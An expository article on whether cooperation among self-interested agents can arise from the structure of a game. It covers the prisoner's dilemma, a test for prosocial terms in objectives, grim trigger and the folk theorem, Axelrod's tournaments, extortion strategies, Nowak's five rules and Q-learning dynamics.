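# Whether cooperation can emerge from the formal structure of an objective without being specified as a value

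## What would it mean for cooperation to emerge rather than be specified?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results also depend on what others choose. One of its oldest problems is that two parties can each choose sensibly for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. One solution is to make the parties care about each other. Another is to leave their aims alone and find a feature of the situation, such as the prospect of meeting again, that leads parties who care only about their own results to cooperate. When the second solution works, people often say that cooperation emerged from the structure of the problem without anyone specifying it. That strong claim is easy to make wrongly, because an objective can include a concern for others that is hard to recognize as one.

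### The prisoner's dilemma

An *objective* is the quantity an agent, or a designer, tries to make as large as possible. A *payoff* is the number an agent receives from an outcome, standing for how well that outcome serves its own objective. In the prisoner's dilemma two players, Row and Column, each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Row's payoff comes first in each cell:

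| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) applies these same numbers to a story by the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, in which two soldiers must each man a mortar or flee. If both stay, they stop the enemy but are almost surely hurt. If both flee, the enemy captures them. If only one flees, that soldier escapes and the other dies. The game is older than this story. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play it a hundred times in early 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences for an audience of psychologists.

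If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 for cooperating and 3 for defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Row gets 1 more by defecting in either case, so defection *strictly dominates* cooperation. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) explains that fixing the other player's move leaves a one-person choice between two numbers, and defection gives the larger number both times. Row doesn't need to know Column's payoffs to see this. Column can reason the same way, and then both defect and get 1 each, although they would each have got 2 by cooperating.

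Mutual defection is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Formally, pᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ pᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative s′ᵢ, where p is the payoff and s₋ᵢ is the other players' strategies. A player who switches to cooperation alone sees its payoff fall from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because a player who switches to defection alone raises its payoff from 2 to 3. Yet moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is a *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Games with this structure are called *social dilemmas*.

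A *self-interested agent* is one whose objective contains only its own payoffs. Such an agent need not be greedy. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two charitable funds with $10,000 each to give away. Both value a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units, and each values a dollar spent cleaning the streets of its own town at 3. In tens of thousands of units, each fund scores 4 if both fight warming and 3 if both clean streets. If only one fights warming, it scores 2 and the other scores 5. Subtracting 2 from every score gives the table above. Neither fund is selfish in the ordinary sense, but both are self-interested because neither one's objective includes the other's score.

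### Why behaviour does not settle the matter

*Cooperation* here means acting so that all the players do better than if each took its own short-run advantage, whatever their reasons for doing so. Sobel (2005), in *Interdependent Preferences and Reciprocity*, distinguishes two reasons people return favours. They may want to keep a profitable relationship going (instrumental reciprocity), or they may have a preference for repaying kindness, even at a loss (intrinsic reciprocity).

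It is hard to tell from people's behaviour whether they are acting on a value or for their own benefit. Sobel gives the example of Paul, a fired executive who destroys company files. Paul may resent an injustice, or he may expect a reputation for hitting back to benefit him later. The two explanations predict different things. If Paul wants the reputation, he has less reason to sabotage the company when he is older, because he has less future to protect. If he resents an injustice, it matters whether his boss had any choice about firing him. But Sobel concedes that for any single act, one can usually build a just-so story from one's favourite kind of explanation. *Reputational concerns, not altruism, motivate restraint when gambling with other people's money* makes the same point about theft, which a purely selfish person may avoid for fear of prison and so look altruistic.

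To find out whether cooperation came from the structure of an objective, we have to look at the objective. This is easier for a program trained on an explicit reward, because someone wrote the formula down, than for people, whose objectives we mostly have to guess.

### A test for a specified value

A *prosocial term* is a part of an agent's objective that rises or falls with other agents' payoffs. We can test for one by holding the agent's own payoffs fixed, changing everyone else's, and checking whether the objective changes. If it doesn't, the objective includes no value placed on the other agents, and any cooperation has to come from something else.

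The idea is close to Sobel's definition of selfish preferences, those that do not directly depend on what others consume. The word "directly" matters because a self-interested agent may still act differently when other people's payoffs change, since it expects them to act differently. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example in which two researchers, Row and Column, choose between problems C and D. Row is happy with either problem so long as they collaborate, while Column strictly prefers C. If Row knows this, Row picks C. If Column's preference is reversed and Row knows it, Row picks D. Row's action has changed but its objective hasn't, so its preferences still fit Sobel's definition.

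A formal relative of the test already exists for learning rules. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell call a rule "uncoupled" if a player's updates may depend on everybody's behaviour and on the player's own payoff function, but not on the other players' payoff functions. *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (2026) describes their theorem that, for some families of games, no uncoupled rule converges to Nash equilibrium. The proof uses the same method as the test. It changes one number in one player's payoffs in a three-player game, which shifts the equilibrium strategy of a second player whose own payoffs stay the same. The second player's uncoupled rule cannot depend on that change, so it must stay still at both the old equilibrium and the new one, and nothing in it pulls the player back to the right one. The running game has a different problem,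 because its equilibrium is easy to find but is mutual defection.

We can apply the test to three agents in the running game by cutting Column's payoff for mutual cooperation from 2 to 0 and leaving Row's payoffs unchanged.

A selfish Row values mutual cooperation at 2 before the change and 2 after it. Row passes, and defects both times.

Row's next objective is "my payoff plus w times Column's". With w at one half, Row values mutual cooperation at 3 before the change and at 2 after it, so Row fails. In the original table, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, whatever the other does, so Row stops preferring to defect exactly when w reaches one half. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, generalize this threshold. They add a share α of the total payoff to each player's own payoff, and look for the smallest α at which some best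 outcome for the group becomes a Nash equilibrium. For this game that α is 1, which is equivalent to a w of one half because the player's own payoff then counts twice and the other's once. The smallest α depends on the ratio between what a deviator gains and what the group loses as a result, here 1 to 1. In some games, including their models of an overgrazed commons and of firms undercutting each other's prices, this ratio has no upper limit, so no finite α is enough.

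Designers of learning agents routinely add prosocial terms to the objective. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, list three standard ones: a bonus that grows with the others' average outcome, a fixed ratio between one's own outcome and theirs, and a penalty for being ahead or behind. In their game Escape Room, five agents are shut in, three must pull a lever, losing 1 point each, and anyone then standing at the door gains 10. The best possible group score is 17. Agents that learn only from their own rewards never learn to pull the lever and score 0, while the best of the agents with a social term reach 17. Prosocial terms succeed here, but this is not evidence that cooperation emerges without them.

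The last of the three is a team, in which Row and Column share one reward, the sum of their payoffs. Both now get 4 if they both cooperate, 3 if exactly one defects and 2 if both do. Cooperation is now the dominant choice, so the dilemma is gone. Game theorists call this a *common-payoff game* because every player receives the same payoff from each outcome. The shared reward fails the test, because the change to Column's payoff lowers the sum from 4 to 2, and that sum is Row's objective. The test has to use the separate payoffs, because once they are added there is only one number to vary. Cooperation was part of the objective from the start, so a team that learns to work together is learning how to do what it was already rewarded for.

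Cooperation can still be hard when agents share a reward. If two joint plans are equally good, the reward does not determine which plan each agent should follow, and as Garrido-Merchán stresses, treating the team as a single decision-maker hides this problem. *Nearly* shared rewards can fail badly. In an example from Conitzer and Oesterheld, two AI agents each provide half of a service and choose a quality from 0 to 7. Each receives the lower of the two qualities as its reward, plus a bonus of 4 if its own quality is the lower one, or 2 if they tie. If both choose 7, they get 9 each, but an agent that drops to 6 alone gets 10. At every tie above 0, each agent gains by going one lower, and the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0 and get 2 each. A designer can therefore include the common good in both agents' objectives and still not get cooperation.

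### Cases the test gets wrong

The agents that Mohamed and colleagues built in 2026 never see each other's rewards. Each agent learns a model of its own reward, uses it to estimate the others' rewards from what it sees them do, and feeds those estimates into the social term of its objective. Changing the others' true payoffs therefore leaves the objective unchanged. In one experiment, two of five agents valued an apple at 2 and the other three valued it at 1, but the three kept scoring the two agents' apples by their own standard. Taken literally, the test would imply that cooperation was not specified in these agents. This is plainly wrong, because their reward includes a term for other agents' welfare, however inaccurate the estimates in it. The sensible fix is to treat any stand-in for the others' payoffs as if it were the payoffs themselves.

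A designer can also encourage cooperation without a prosocial term by editing the agent's own payoffs. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two language-model agents, one of them a "shaper" trained to steer how its partner learns. The researchers changed the shaper's payoff table so that mutual cooperation gave it the highest payoff. All runs then ended in mutual cooperation, with average rewards of 5.88 for the shaper and 2.86 for its partner. The shaper passes the test because its objective contains only its own payoffs, but its willingness to cooperate came from the researchers' edit. Its partner had the ordinary payoff table and cooperated in response to the shaper's behavior. The test should therefore also check whether the payoffs in the objective are those of the game under discussion.

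A prosocial term can also arise without anyone specifying it. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* studies populations in which the payoffs of a game determine who reproduces, and examines when selection favours individuals who value others' success for its own sake. Such an individual fails the test because its objective contains a prosocial term, but it would be odd to say that anyone specified that term. It is fairer to say that the value emerged first and the cooperation followed from it.

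### Where structure can enter

If the agents pass, something else has to do the work. There are five candidates.

- **The interaction.** The same players may meet again, so that defecting today costs something tomorrow.
- **What the agents know about each other.** A program might read its opponent's code, or know that it faces a copy of itself.
- **The rules.** In the running game, a fine of anything over 1 for defecting makes cooperation the dominant choice.
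- **The learning rule**, meaning the procedure by which an agent changes its behaviour in the light of the payoffs it has received.
- **The formula that combines utilities**, where a single objective stands for a whole group. Economists call it a *welfare function*.

The fine is a somewhat doubtful example of emergence. Both players remain self-interested and both pass, but somebody chose to punish defection rather than cooperation, presumably because they wanted the players to do well. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish the perspective of an individual pursuing its own goals among others from that of a planner pursuing some notion of social welfare for the population. The planner's objective can include a value that no player's objective contains.

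Unlike the other cases, the welfare function is designed to respond to everybody's payoffs, so it is bound to fail the test and we learn nothing from its failure. We can instead ask whether the formula follows from premises that do not already contain it.

### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Game theory studies whether selfish agents will cooperate, a question about what happens that one can answer with a proof or an experiment. Whether a formula can determine what counts as good for a group is a question about how to rank outcomes, so observing agents can't answer it. That question belongs mostly to social choice theory, the study of collective decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on game theory and ethics makes a related distinction between using games to explain moral norms and using them to justify those norms.

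Agents can cooperate with each other without producing an outcome that is good for everyone affected. For example, sellers who jointly keep prices high are cooperating, but their customers would rather they stopped. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't show this difference, because both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and any reasonable formula would rank those outcomes the same way.

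Even in a Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation need not have the highest total payoff. If all of Column's payoffs are multiplied by ten, nothing changes for two self-interested players. Defection still dominates, mutual defection is still the only equilibrium, and both players still prefer mutual cooperation to it. That reasoning never compares Row's payoffs with Column's, but a formula that adds them does. Mutual cooperation now totals 22, while the outcome in which Row cooperates and Column defects totals 30, so maximizing the sum now means choosing that outcome. The usual utilities, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern built from a person's preferences between gambles, have no natural zero or unit, so the multiplied payoffs represent Column's preferences equally well. Preferring the original table for adding payoffs therefore requires an *interpersonal comparison*, a judgement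 that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another person's loss.

The same gap appears in experiments. In Clean Up, another of the games that Mohamed and colleagues used, five agents eat apples that grow only if somebody cleans a river, and cleaning brings no reward. One group, whose agents saw each other's true rewards and valued them, harvested 1,530 apples. The two agents with the lowest returns did 96% of the cleaning, and one of them got no reward at all. A second group, whose agents were averse to inequality, harvested about 12% less but split both the cleaning and the apples roughly equally. Both groups cooperated, but the first had the larger total harvest, while the second had the higher Nash welfare, a measure based on multiplying the agents' returns together (270 to 70).

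## When does repeated play make cooperation pay for selfish agents?

Row and Column defect in a single round of the running game because neither's move can affect a later round. If they keep playing with no fixed last round, each can base its future moves on what the other does in the current round, so a player that defects may lose more later than it gains now.

The *discount factor* δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of the next round's payoff relative to this round's. A player who gets 2 in every round values the whole stream at 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, which adds up to 2/(1 − δ). The algebra is the same whether δ represents the player's patience, which is part of its objective, or the probability of another round, which is a fact about the situation.

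### Grim trigger

*Grim trigger* is the strategy of cooperating until somebody defects and then defecting forever. If Column plays it, Row has two streams to compare:

- Keep cooperating: 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ)
- Defect now: 3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both values by 1 − δ shows that cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, or δ ≥ 1/2. At δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 20 and defecting 12, while at δ = 0.25 they are worth about 2.7 and 3.3. Waiting a few rounds before defecting doesn't help Row, because it would face the same comparison then. Column is in the same position, so grim trigger on both sides is a Nash equilibrium when δ ≥ 1/2.

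The threat is also believable, because once somebody has defected, both players expect defection forever, and neither gains by cooperating alone. Game theorists call an equilibrium *subgame perfect* if it remains an equilibrium after every possible history of play, including those in which somebody has defected.

Grim trigger passes the test for a prosocial term because Row's objective is the discounted sum of Row's own payoffs, with no weight on Column's. If we cut Column's payoff for mutual cooperation from 2 to 0, Row would stop cooperating, but only because the threat of permanent defection would no longer deter Column, who would get 1 a round from permanent mutual defection and 0 from permanent mutual cooperation.

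### The folk theorem

Repetition lets patient players sustain almost any division of payoffs, not only the cooperative one. This result is called the *folk theorem* because game theorists knew it by the 1950s, before anyone had published a proof. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, state it using each player's *reservation value*, the lowest payoff that the other players can force on a player who responds as well as it can. In the running game this value is 1, because Column can hold Row to 1 by always defecting but cannot push Row lower.

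Suppose some mix of the one-round game's outcomes gives every player an average payoff above its reservation value. If the players discount the future little enough, the infinitely repeated game has a Nash equilibrium in which each player gets exactly that average. ("Average" here means 1 − δ times the discounted sum, so a payoff of 2 in every round averages 2. The players can mix outcomes by following a random signal that they all see, or approximately by taking turns.) The proof generalizes grim trigger. Everybody follows the plan, and if one player departs from it, the others hold that player to its reservation value forever. When δ is close to 1, this loss is bigger than any one-off gain.

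In the running game, the payoffs that Row and Column can sustain fill a four-sided region with corners at (1, 1), (2.5, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 2.5). Mutual cooperation gives (2, 2), but the region also includes very unequal outcomes near (2.5, 1). Suppose play repeats a five-round cycle in which both players cooperate for three rounds, then Row defects for two while Column cooperates. Row averages 2.4 per round and Column 1.2. If both players respond to any departure from this pattern with permanent defection, the pattern is an equilibrium at δ = 0.95. Column is most tempted to defect in the last cooperative round before Row's two defections. Even then, continuing is worth 23.6 to Column and defecting is worth 3 + 0.95 × 20 = 22, so Column does better by accepting the exploitation.

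Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are, because neither gains by cooperating with someone who will defect regardless. Repeated play therefore has multiple equilibria, which the economist Jean Tirole called "an embarrassment of riches", and selfish players can end up cooperating, exploiting each other or both defecting.

With three or more players, subgame perfection is harder to achieve because holding an offender to its reservation value may hurt the players who punish it. Fudenberg and Maskin solve this by rewarding the punishers, which requires that players' payoffs can vary separately. If all players always receive the same payoff, as in a team with a shared reward, rewarding a punisher also rewards the offender.

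### Which equilibrium do people reach?

Economists who study the repeated prisoner's dilemma in the laboratory usually pay subjects for their points and end each game at random, so that the chance of another round serves as δ. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. In the first round of the seventh repeated game, 14% of subjects cooperated in treatments where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, and 49% did where it could. Cooperation was therefore more common where it could be an equilibrium, as the theory predicts, but about half of the subjects still defected in those treatments.

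One reason is that grim trigger is a good reply only if the other player is likely enough to cooperate too. Suppose Row thinks that Column plays grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always defects. In the running game, Row does better with grim trigger than by always defecting when p is above (1 − δ)/δ. At δ = 1/2, Row has to be certain that Column plays grim trigger. At δ = 2/3 even odds are enough, and at δ = 0.9 one chance in nine is enough. Game theorists call cooperation *risk dominant* when even odds are enough. In the running game, this requires a δ of at least 2/3, compared with 1/2 when Row is certain of Column.

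Dal Bó and Fréchette found that the required confidence predicts behaviour better than the equilibrium condition alone. People cooperated about as rarely as in one-round games when cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk dominant. When it was risk dominant, 56% cooperated by the seventh game and 63% by the fifteenth, and the rate rose as the required confidence fell. Most people still defected in some risk-dominant treatments. Communication also helps determine which equilibrium people play. Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, derives a different critical discount factor for players who can communicate before choosing their strategies, and finds that it helps predict cooperation in the laboratory.

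### A known last round

All of this depends on the players not knowing when the game will end. Suppose Row and Column know that they will play exactly ten rounds. In round ten, cooperating can't bring any later benefit, so both defect. In round nine, both know that they will defect in round ten whatever happens now, so cooperating again brings no later benefit and they defect. The same reasoning applies to round eight, and so on back to the first. By this reasoning, called *backward induction*, defection in every round is the only equilibrium outcome, however many rounds the players know they will play.

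People don't quite behave this way. They often cooperate early in a long finite game and stop near the end, a pattern Dal Bó and Fréchette describe as a hallmark of games with a known last round. In most of the experiments they review, subjects with enough experience cooperate more when the end is random than when it is fixed, although the overall level of cooperation did not differ in one experiment on contributions to a public good.

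One explanation keeps the players selfish but makes them slightly unsure of each other. If there is a small chance that Column is a type of player who cooperates until Row defects, Row has a reason to cooperate for most of the game, and a selfish Column has a reason to cooperate too, to keep Row unsure. But Fudenberg and Maskin proved that a modeller can get any outcome the infinite game allows by choosing which odd behaviour the players suspect, however small its probability, so a modeller who gets cooperation this way has partly chosen it.

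### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, to find out which strategies work. The first tournament had 14 entries. Anatol Rapoport won with *tit for tat*, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 63 strategies, and tit for tat won again. He attributed its success to its being nice (never the first to defect), quick to retaliate, forgiving, unenvious and simple.

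In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025), Knight, Campbell and colleagues restored the surviving Fortran code and replayed the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63% of the replays. A similar but more elaborate strategy by Otto Borufsen, which checks every 25 turns whether its opponent looks random or hostile, won 31%. A different set of random numbers in 1980 could therefore easily have produced a different winner.

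The mix of entrants also favoured tit for tat. Entrants to the second tournament knew the results of the first, and many wrote programs to resemble tit for tat or to cooperate with it. On average the strategies cooperated 75% of the time. The programs had no prosocial term, but the people who wrote them had a good idea of what opponents to expect, and this expectation helped determine which equilibrium they reached.

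The ranking changed when Knight and colleagues ran a tournament with a different field of 272 strategies. Computer search procedures had produced eleven of the top fifteen, and the best of the original entries, Borufsen's program, came sixteenth. The new leaders mostly cooperated with one another but took advantage of weaker strategies, which doesn't fit Axelrod's advice very well.

Mistakes can also disrupt cooperation. If one of two cooperating tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they start taking turns defecting, because each retaliates for the other's last defection. In the running game, each then averages 1.5 instead of 2. When every move had a 1% chance of being flipped, average cooperation among the original entries fell from 75% to 65%, and Borufsen's program finished ahead of tit for tat.

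*Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) describes two strategies that can restore cooperation after an accidental defection. *Generous tit for tat* sometimes cooperates after its partner defects, half the time with the running game's payoffs. *Win-stay, lose-shift* repeats its last move after a good payoff (here 2 or 3) and switches after a bad one (0 or 1). If one of two win-stay, lose-shift players defects by accident, it gets 3 and defects again, while its partner gets 0 and switches to defection. Both then get 1, so both switch back to cooperation two rounds after the mistake.

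### Extortion

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that a simple strategy can force an unequal split on an opponent. Tit for tat gives both players the same payoff in the long run, and for thirty years people had tended to assume that no simple strategy could do otherwise. Press and Dyson consider strategies that depend only on the previous round. Four probabilities of cooperating fully describe each strategy, one for each previous outcome, in the order CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own move first.

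Suppose Row uses the probabilities 0.8, 0, 0.8 and 0. This is a stingy tit for tat. Row answers every defection with a defection, but returns only four out of five of Column's acts of cooperation. If Column always cooperates, then Row cooperates 80% of the time, and the long-run averages are:

- Row: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2
- Column: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6

Column can try something else, but Press and Dyson's algebra ties the two scores together whatever Column does. If s is a player's long-run average, Row's strategy enforces

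s(Row) − 1 = 2 × (s(Column) − 1)

so Row always gets twice as much above the mutual-defection payoff as Column gets. If Column cooperates at random half the time, Row averages 1.6 and Column 1.3. If Column always defects, both get 1. Column therefore does best for itself by cooperating fully, and this gives Row the most as well. The factor of 2 is Row's choice. Press and Dyson give a formula for strategies with any factor from 1 upward, and a factor of 1 includes ordinary tit for tat.

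Row uses Column's self-interest to get it to cooperate, much as grim trigger does, and keeps most of the gains without caring about Column. The folk theorem also allows this unequal bargain, but here Row can impose it alone on any opponent that simply adjusts its behaviour to raise its own score.

If Column realizes that Row might change its strategy, it can also refuse to cooperate, at a cost to both, until Row offers better terms. Press and Dyson compare this to the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Plain tit for tat refuses in this way without reasoning about Row. Against Row's stingy strategy, it slides into mutual defection, and Row gets 1 instead of the 2 it would get by playing fair. *Outlearning extortioners* (Chen and Fu, 2023) investigates "unbending" strategies as a way to foster fairness in such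 matches.

Extortion also fails when both players use it. If each demands twice the other's surplus, the only scores that satisfy both demands are 1 and 1. This is a good reason to expect extortioners to do badly once they are common, and *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* reports that later work found them evolutionarily unstable. When Knight and colleagues added strategies of Press and Dyson's general type to Axelrod's field, those strategies finished throughout the ranking, and a generous one won overall.

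Extortion can still succeed against people. In the laboratory experiments of *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, human subjects played against computer programs. The extortionate programs earned more than the generous ones when the games were long enough and the subjects knew that their opponent was a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs ended up averaging more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation. Perhaps people see little point in resisting a program that they can't shame into changing its strategy.

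### Reputation among strangers

Many dealings are between people who will never meet again. Column may still have a reason to cooperate with Row if Column's next partner can find out how Column treated Row, because third parties can then punish Column for defecting. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, surveys what this requires. In the simplest models, it is enough that anyone who meets a defector starts defecting on everyone, since the defection spreads and eventually hurts whoever began it. But a single player who defects for no good reason can then ruin cooperation for the whole population. Wolitzky argues that with even a few such players, a community needs to direct its sanctions at particular people, and so needs a lot of information about who did what.

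Online marketplaces supply that information with ratings, but a seller with a bad record can leave and come back under a new name. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed that, when honest mistakes sometimes happen, the ease of changing names limits how well everybody can do, however patient they are. Communities can get close to that limit by treating newcomers worse, for example by letting established members sometimes defect on them. Ratings also have to be honest. On eBay in 2006 and 2007, sellers often rated buyers shortly after buyers had rated them, especially when both ratings were bad, which looks a lot like revenge. In 2008 eBay stopped letting sellers give buyers bad ratings.

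Hiding a giver's identity removes the effect of reputation, which helps show whether generosity comes from a value or from the situation. Wolitzky describes an experiment in Kampala, Uganda, in which subjects divided money with a recipient. When the recipient couldn't see who the giver was, subjects were equally generous to members of their own ethnic group and to others. When the recipient could see, they gave substantially more to their own group. If they had cared more about their own group, the difference should have appeared in both conditions. The researchers concluded that people expected sanctions from within their group, so the favoritism came from the situation.

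### Nowak's five rules

Evolution can favour cooperation even when nobody calculates anything, because strategies with higher payoffs leave more copies. Nowak considers a cooperator who pays a cost c to give somebody else a benefit b. The running game has this form, with c = 1, b = 2 and an extra 1 for everybody in every outcome. If individuals meet at random and only once, defectors always do better and cooperators die out. Nowak gives five mechanisms that can prevent this, each with a simple condition:

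| Mechanism | Condition | In the running game | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reciprocity | w > c/b | the chance w of meeting again is above 1/2 | repeated meetings |
| Indirect reciprocity | q > c/b | the chance q of knowing someone's reputation is above 1/2 | information about past conduct |
| Network reciprocity | b/c > k | each individual has fewer than k = 2 neighbours on average | who meets whom |
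| Group selection | b/c > 1 + n/m | the maximum group size n is below the number of groups m | competition between groups |
| Kin selection | r > c/b | relatedness r is above 1/2 | shared genes |

Nowak's rule for direct reciprocity gives the same threshold as grim trigger, although he derives it by comparing tit for tat with constant defection. It is the weakest of three conditions. With w above 1/2, an established population of tit-for-tat players can resist defectors. With w above 2/3, cooperation is risk dominant, as in the laboratory games. Starting cooperation takes a higher w than maintaining it. If payoffs have only a small effect on reproduction, a single tit-for-tat player in a finite population of defectors has a better than random chance of taking over when w is above 3/4.

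Indirect reciprocity also needs a rule for who deserves a good reputation. If refusing to help always counts as bad, people who refuse to help a cheat lose their own good reputation. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, simulated the evolution of such rules and found that selection favoured a simple one, under which helping a good individual or refusing a bad one earns a good reputation and doing the opposite earns a bad one. Nobody has to specify this norm in advance, at least in their model, where selection works on more than one level.

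Kin selection is different in kind because Nowak models it by adding r times the other player's payoff to one's own. This is a prosocial term weighted by relatedness, so r must again exceed one half. Brothers share a gene with probability exactly 1/2, so they fall just short in the running game. By the test, kin cooperate because they share an interest, though nobody specified that interest and an animal need not feel it. *Evolution of Cooperation* explains that sterile worker ants gain reproductively by helping the queen, because she passes on the genes they share with her.

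Group selection falls in between. Defectors reproduce faster inside any mixed group, but groups of cooperators grow and split faster, so the success of each member's descendants depends partly on how the whole group does. Network reciprocity looks more like pure structure, since cooperators survive by forming clusters where they mostly meet each other. Even here the distinction is not clear-cut, because, as Nowak points out, the mathematics of kin selection covers any correlation between the traits of those who interact, whether or not they are relatives. Direct and indirect reciprocity are the clearest cases of cooperation without shared interest, and direct reciprocity can work even between members of different species.

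## Do selfish agents that learn by trial and error reach cooperation?

Two selfish agents that learn by trial and error usually end up defecting. Grim trigger keeps two patient players cooperating once both have adopted it, but these agents don't start with a strategy like that. Each has to find one by trying moves and repeating those that earn higher rewards, while its partner does the same.

### Why two learners end up defecting

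In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions, receives payoffs and shifts towards the actions that have paid more. A common version, *Q-learning*, keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth, including the discounted payoffs that follow it. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε, the *exploration rate*, it picks an action at random to keep learning about the alternatives. Q-learning uses only the agent's own payoffs, unlike learning rules designed to maximize total welfare, so the agent passes the test of having no prosocial term in its objective.

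Suppose Row and Column play single rounds of the running game with no memory of each other's earlier moves. Each player's payoff is always 1 higher from defecting than from cooperating, so both learn to defect more often. But a defector averages 2.8 when its partner cooperates 90% of the time and only 1.2 when its partner cooperates 10% of the time. Both players' average payoffs therefore fall as they learn, even though defecting is always the better choice for each.

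Remembering the previous round makes reciprocity possible, but two new learners rarely find it. Early on, both respond roughly at random, so a player that cooperates is not rewarded for it in the next round. Once both defect, neither sees evidence that its partner could reciprocate cooperation. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi et al., 2024) attributes such failures to two general problems. Repeated games have many equilibria, and learners can settle in a bad one. Each learner also treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment, even though the partner is learning too, partly from the learner's actions.

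### Which strategies can learners hold on to?

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, worked out which strategies are stable for Q-learners that remember the last round. A strategy is stable here if, after every possible last round, the move it prescribes is strictly the best one for a learner who expects both players to follow the strategy from then on. Learners whose estimates start close to such a point settle there. Like Nowak, Geng and colleagues describe the game by the cost c of cooperating and the benefit b to the other player, which are 1 and 2 in the running game. With very little exploration, the conditions on the discount factor δ are:

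| Strategy of both learners | Stable when | In the running game |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | always | always |
| Grim trigger | δ > c/b | δ above 1/2 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | δ > c/(b − c) | never |
| Tit for tat | never | never |
| Always cooperate | never | never |

The condition for win-stay, lose-shift to be stable follows from a single defection. If Row defects while both are cooperating, it gains c at once. Both players defect in the next round, so Row loses b − c, and then both go back to cooperating. Defecting is a mistake only if δ(b − c) is greater than c. Since δ is below 1, this requires b to be more than 2c. In the running game b is exactly 2c, so Row gains 1 now and loses 1 a round later, and the gain always outweighs the discounted loss. The quick recovery that lets win-stay, lose-shift repair accidents also makes the punishment for deliberate defection too small to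 deter it in this game.

Tit for tat fails for another reason. If Column copies Row's last move, cooperating lowers Row's payoff by 1 now and raises it by 2 in the next round, whatever happened in the previous round. Row should therefore always cooperate if δ is above 1/2, even after Column defects, and always defect if δ is below 1/2. Row never has a reason to copy Column, so a pair of learners can't stay at tit for tat.

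That leaves grim trigger as the only cooperative strategy in the table that is ever stable in the running game, but exploration makes its cooperation rare. At an exploration rate of 0.1, each learner makes its less preferred move one time in twenty. A single such defection by either player ends cooperation, which resumes only when both happen to cooperate in the same round through exploration, a chance of one in 400. Two grim-trigger learners would then both cooperate in only about one round in forty.

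Learners do much better when cooperation is worth more. Geng and colleagues simulated a game with b = 5 and c = 1, where win-stay, lose-shift needs a δ of only 1/4 to be stable. Their learners had a δ of 0.999 and began by preferring defection in every situation, yet they moved to win-stay, lose-shift. Always defecting is stable too, and Geng and colleagues attribute the learners' move away from it to chance variation in the small samples of experience used for each update. In a related game with two stable outcomes, learners kept defecting for longer when the samples were larger.

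Reputation can also sustain cooperation among learners. Under Nowak's condition for indirect reciprocity, the chance q of knowing someone's reputation must exceed c/b. In the simplest case Geng and colleagues study, the condition for learners is δq > c/b, because a good reputation brings rewards only later.

### Cooperation by mistake

Q-learners sometimes appear to cooperate even in single rounds with no memory, where defection is the only true equilibrium at any exploration rate. Geng and colleagues show that this can happen when

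ε < 1 − √(c/b)

which is about 0.29 for b = 2 and c = 1. Their analysis concerns two learners with identical estimates, who start out optimistic about what their actions are worth.

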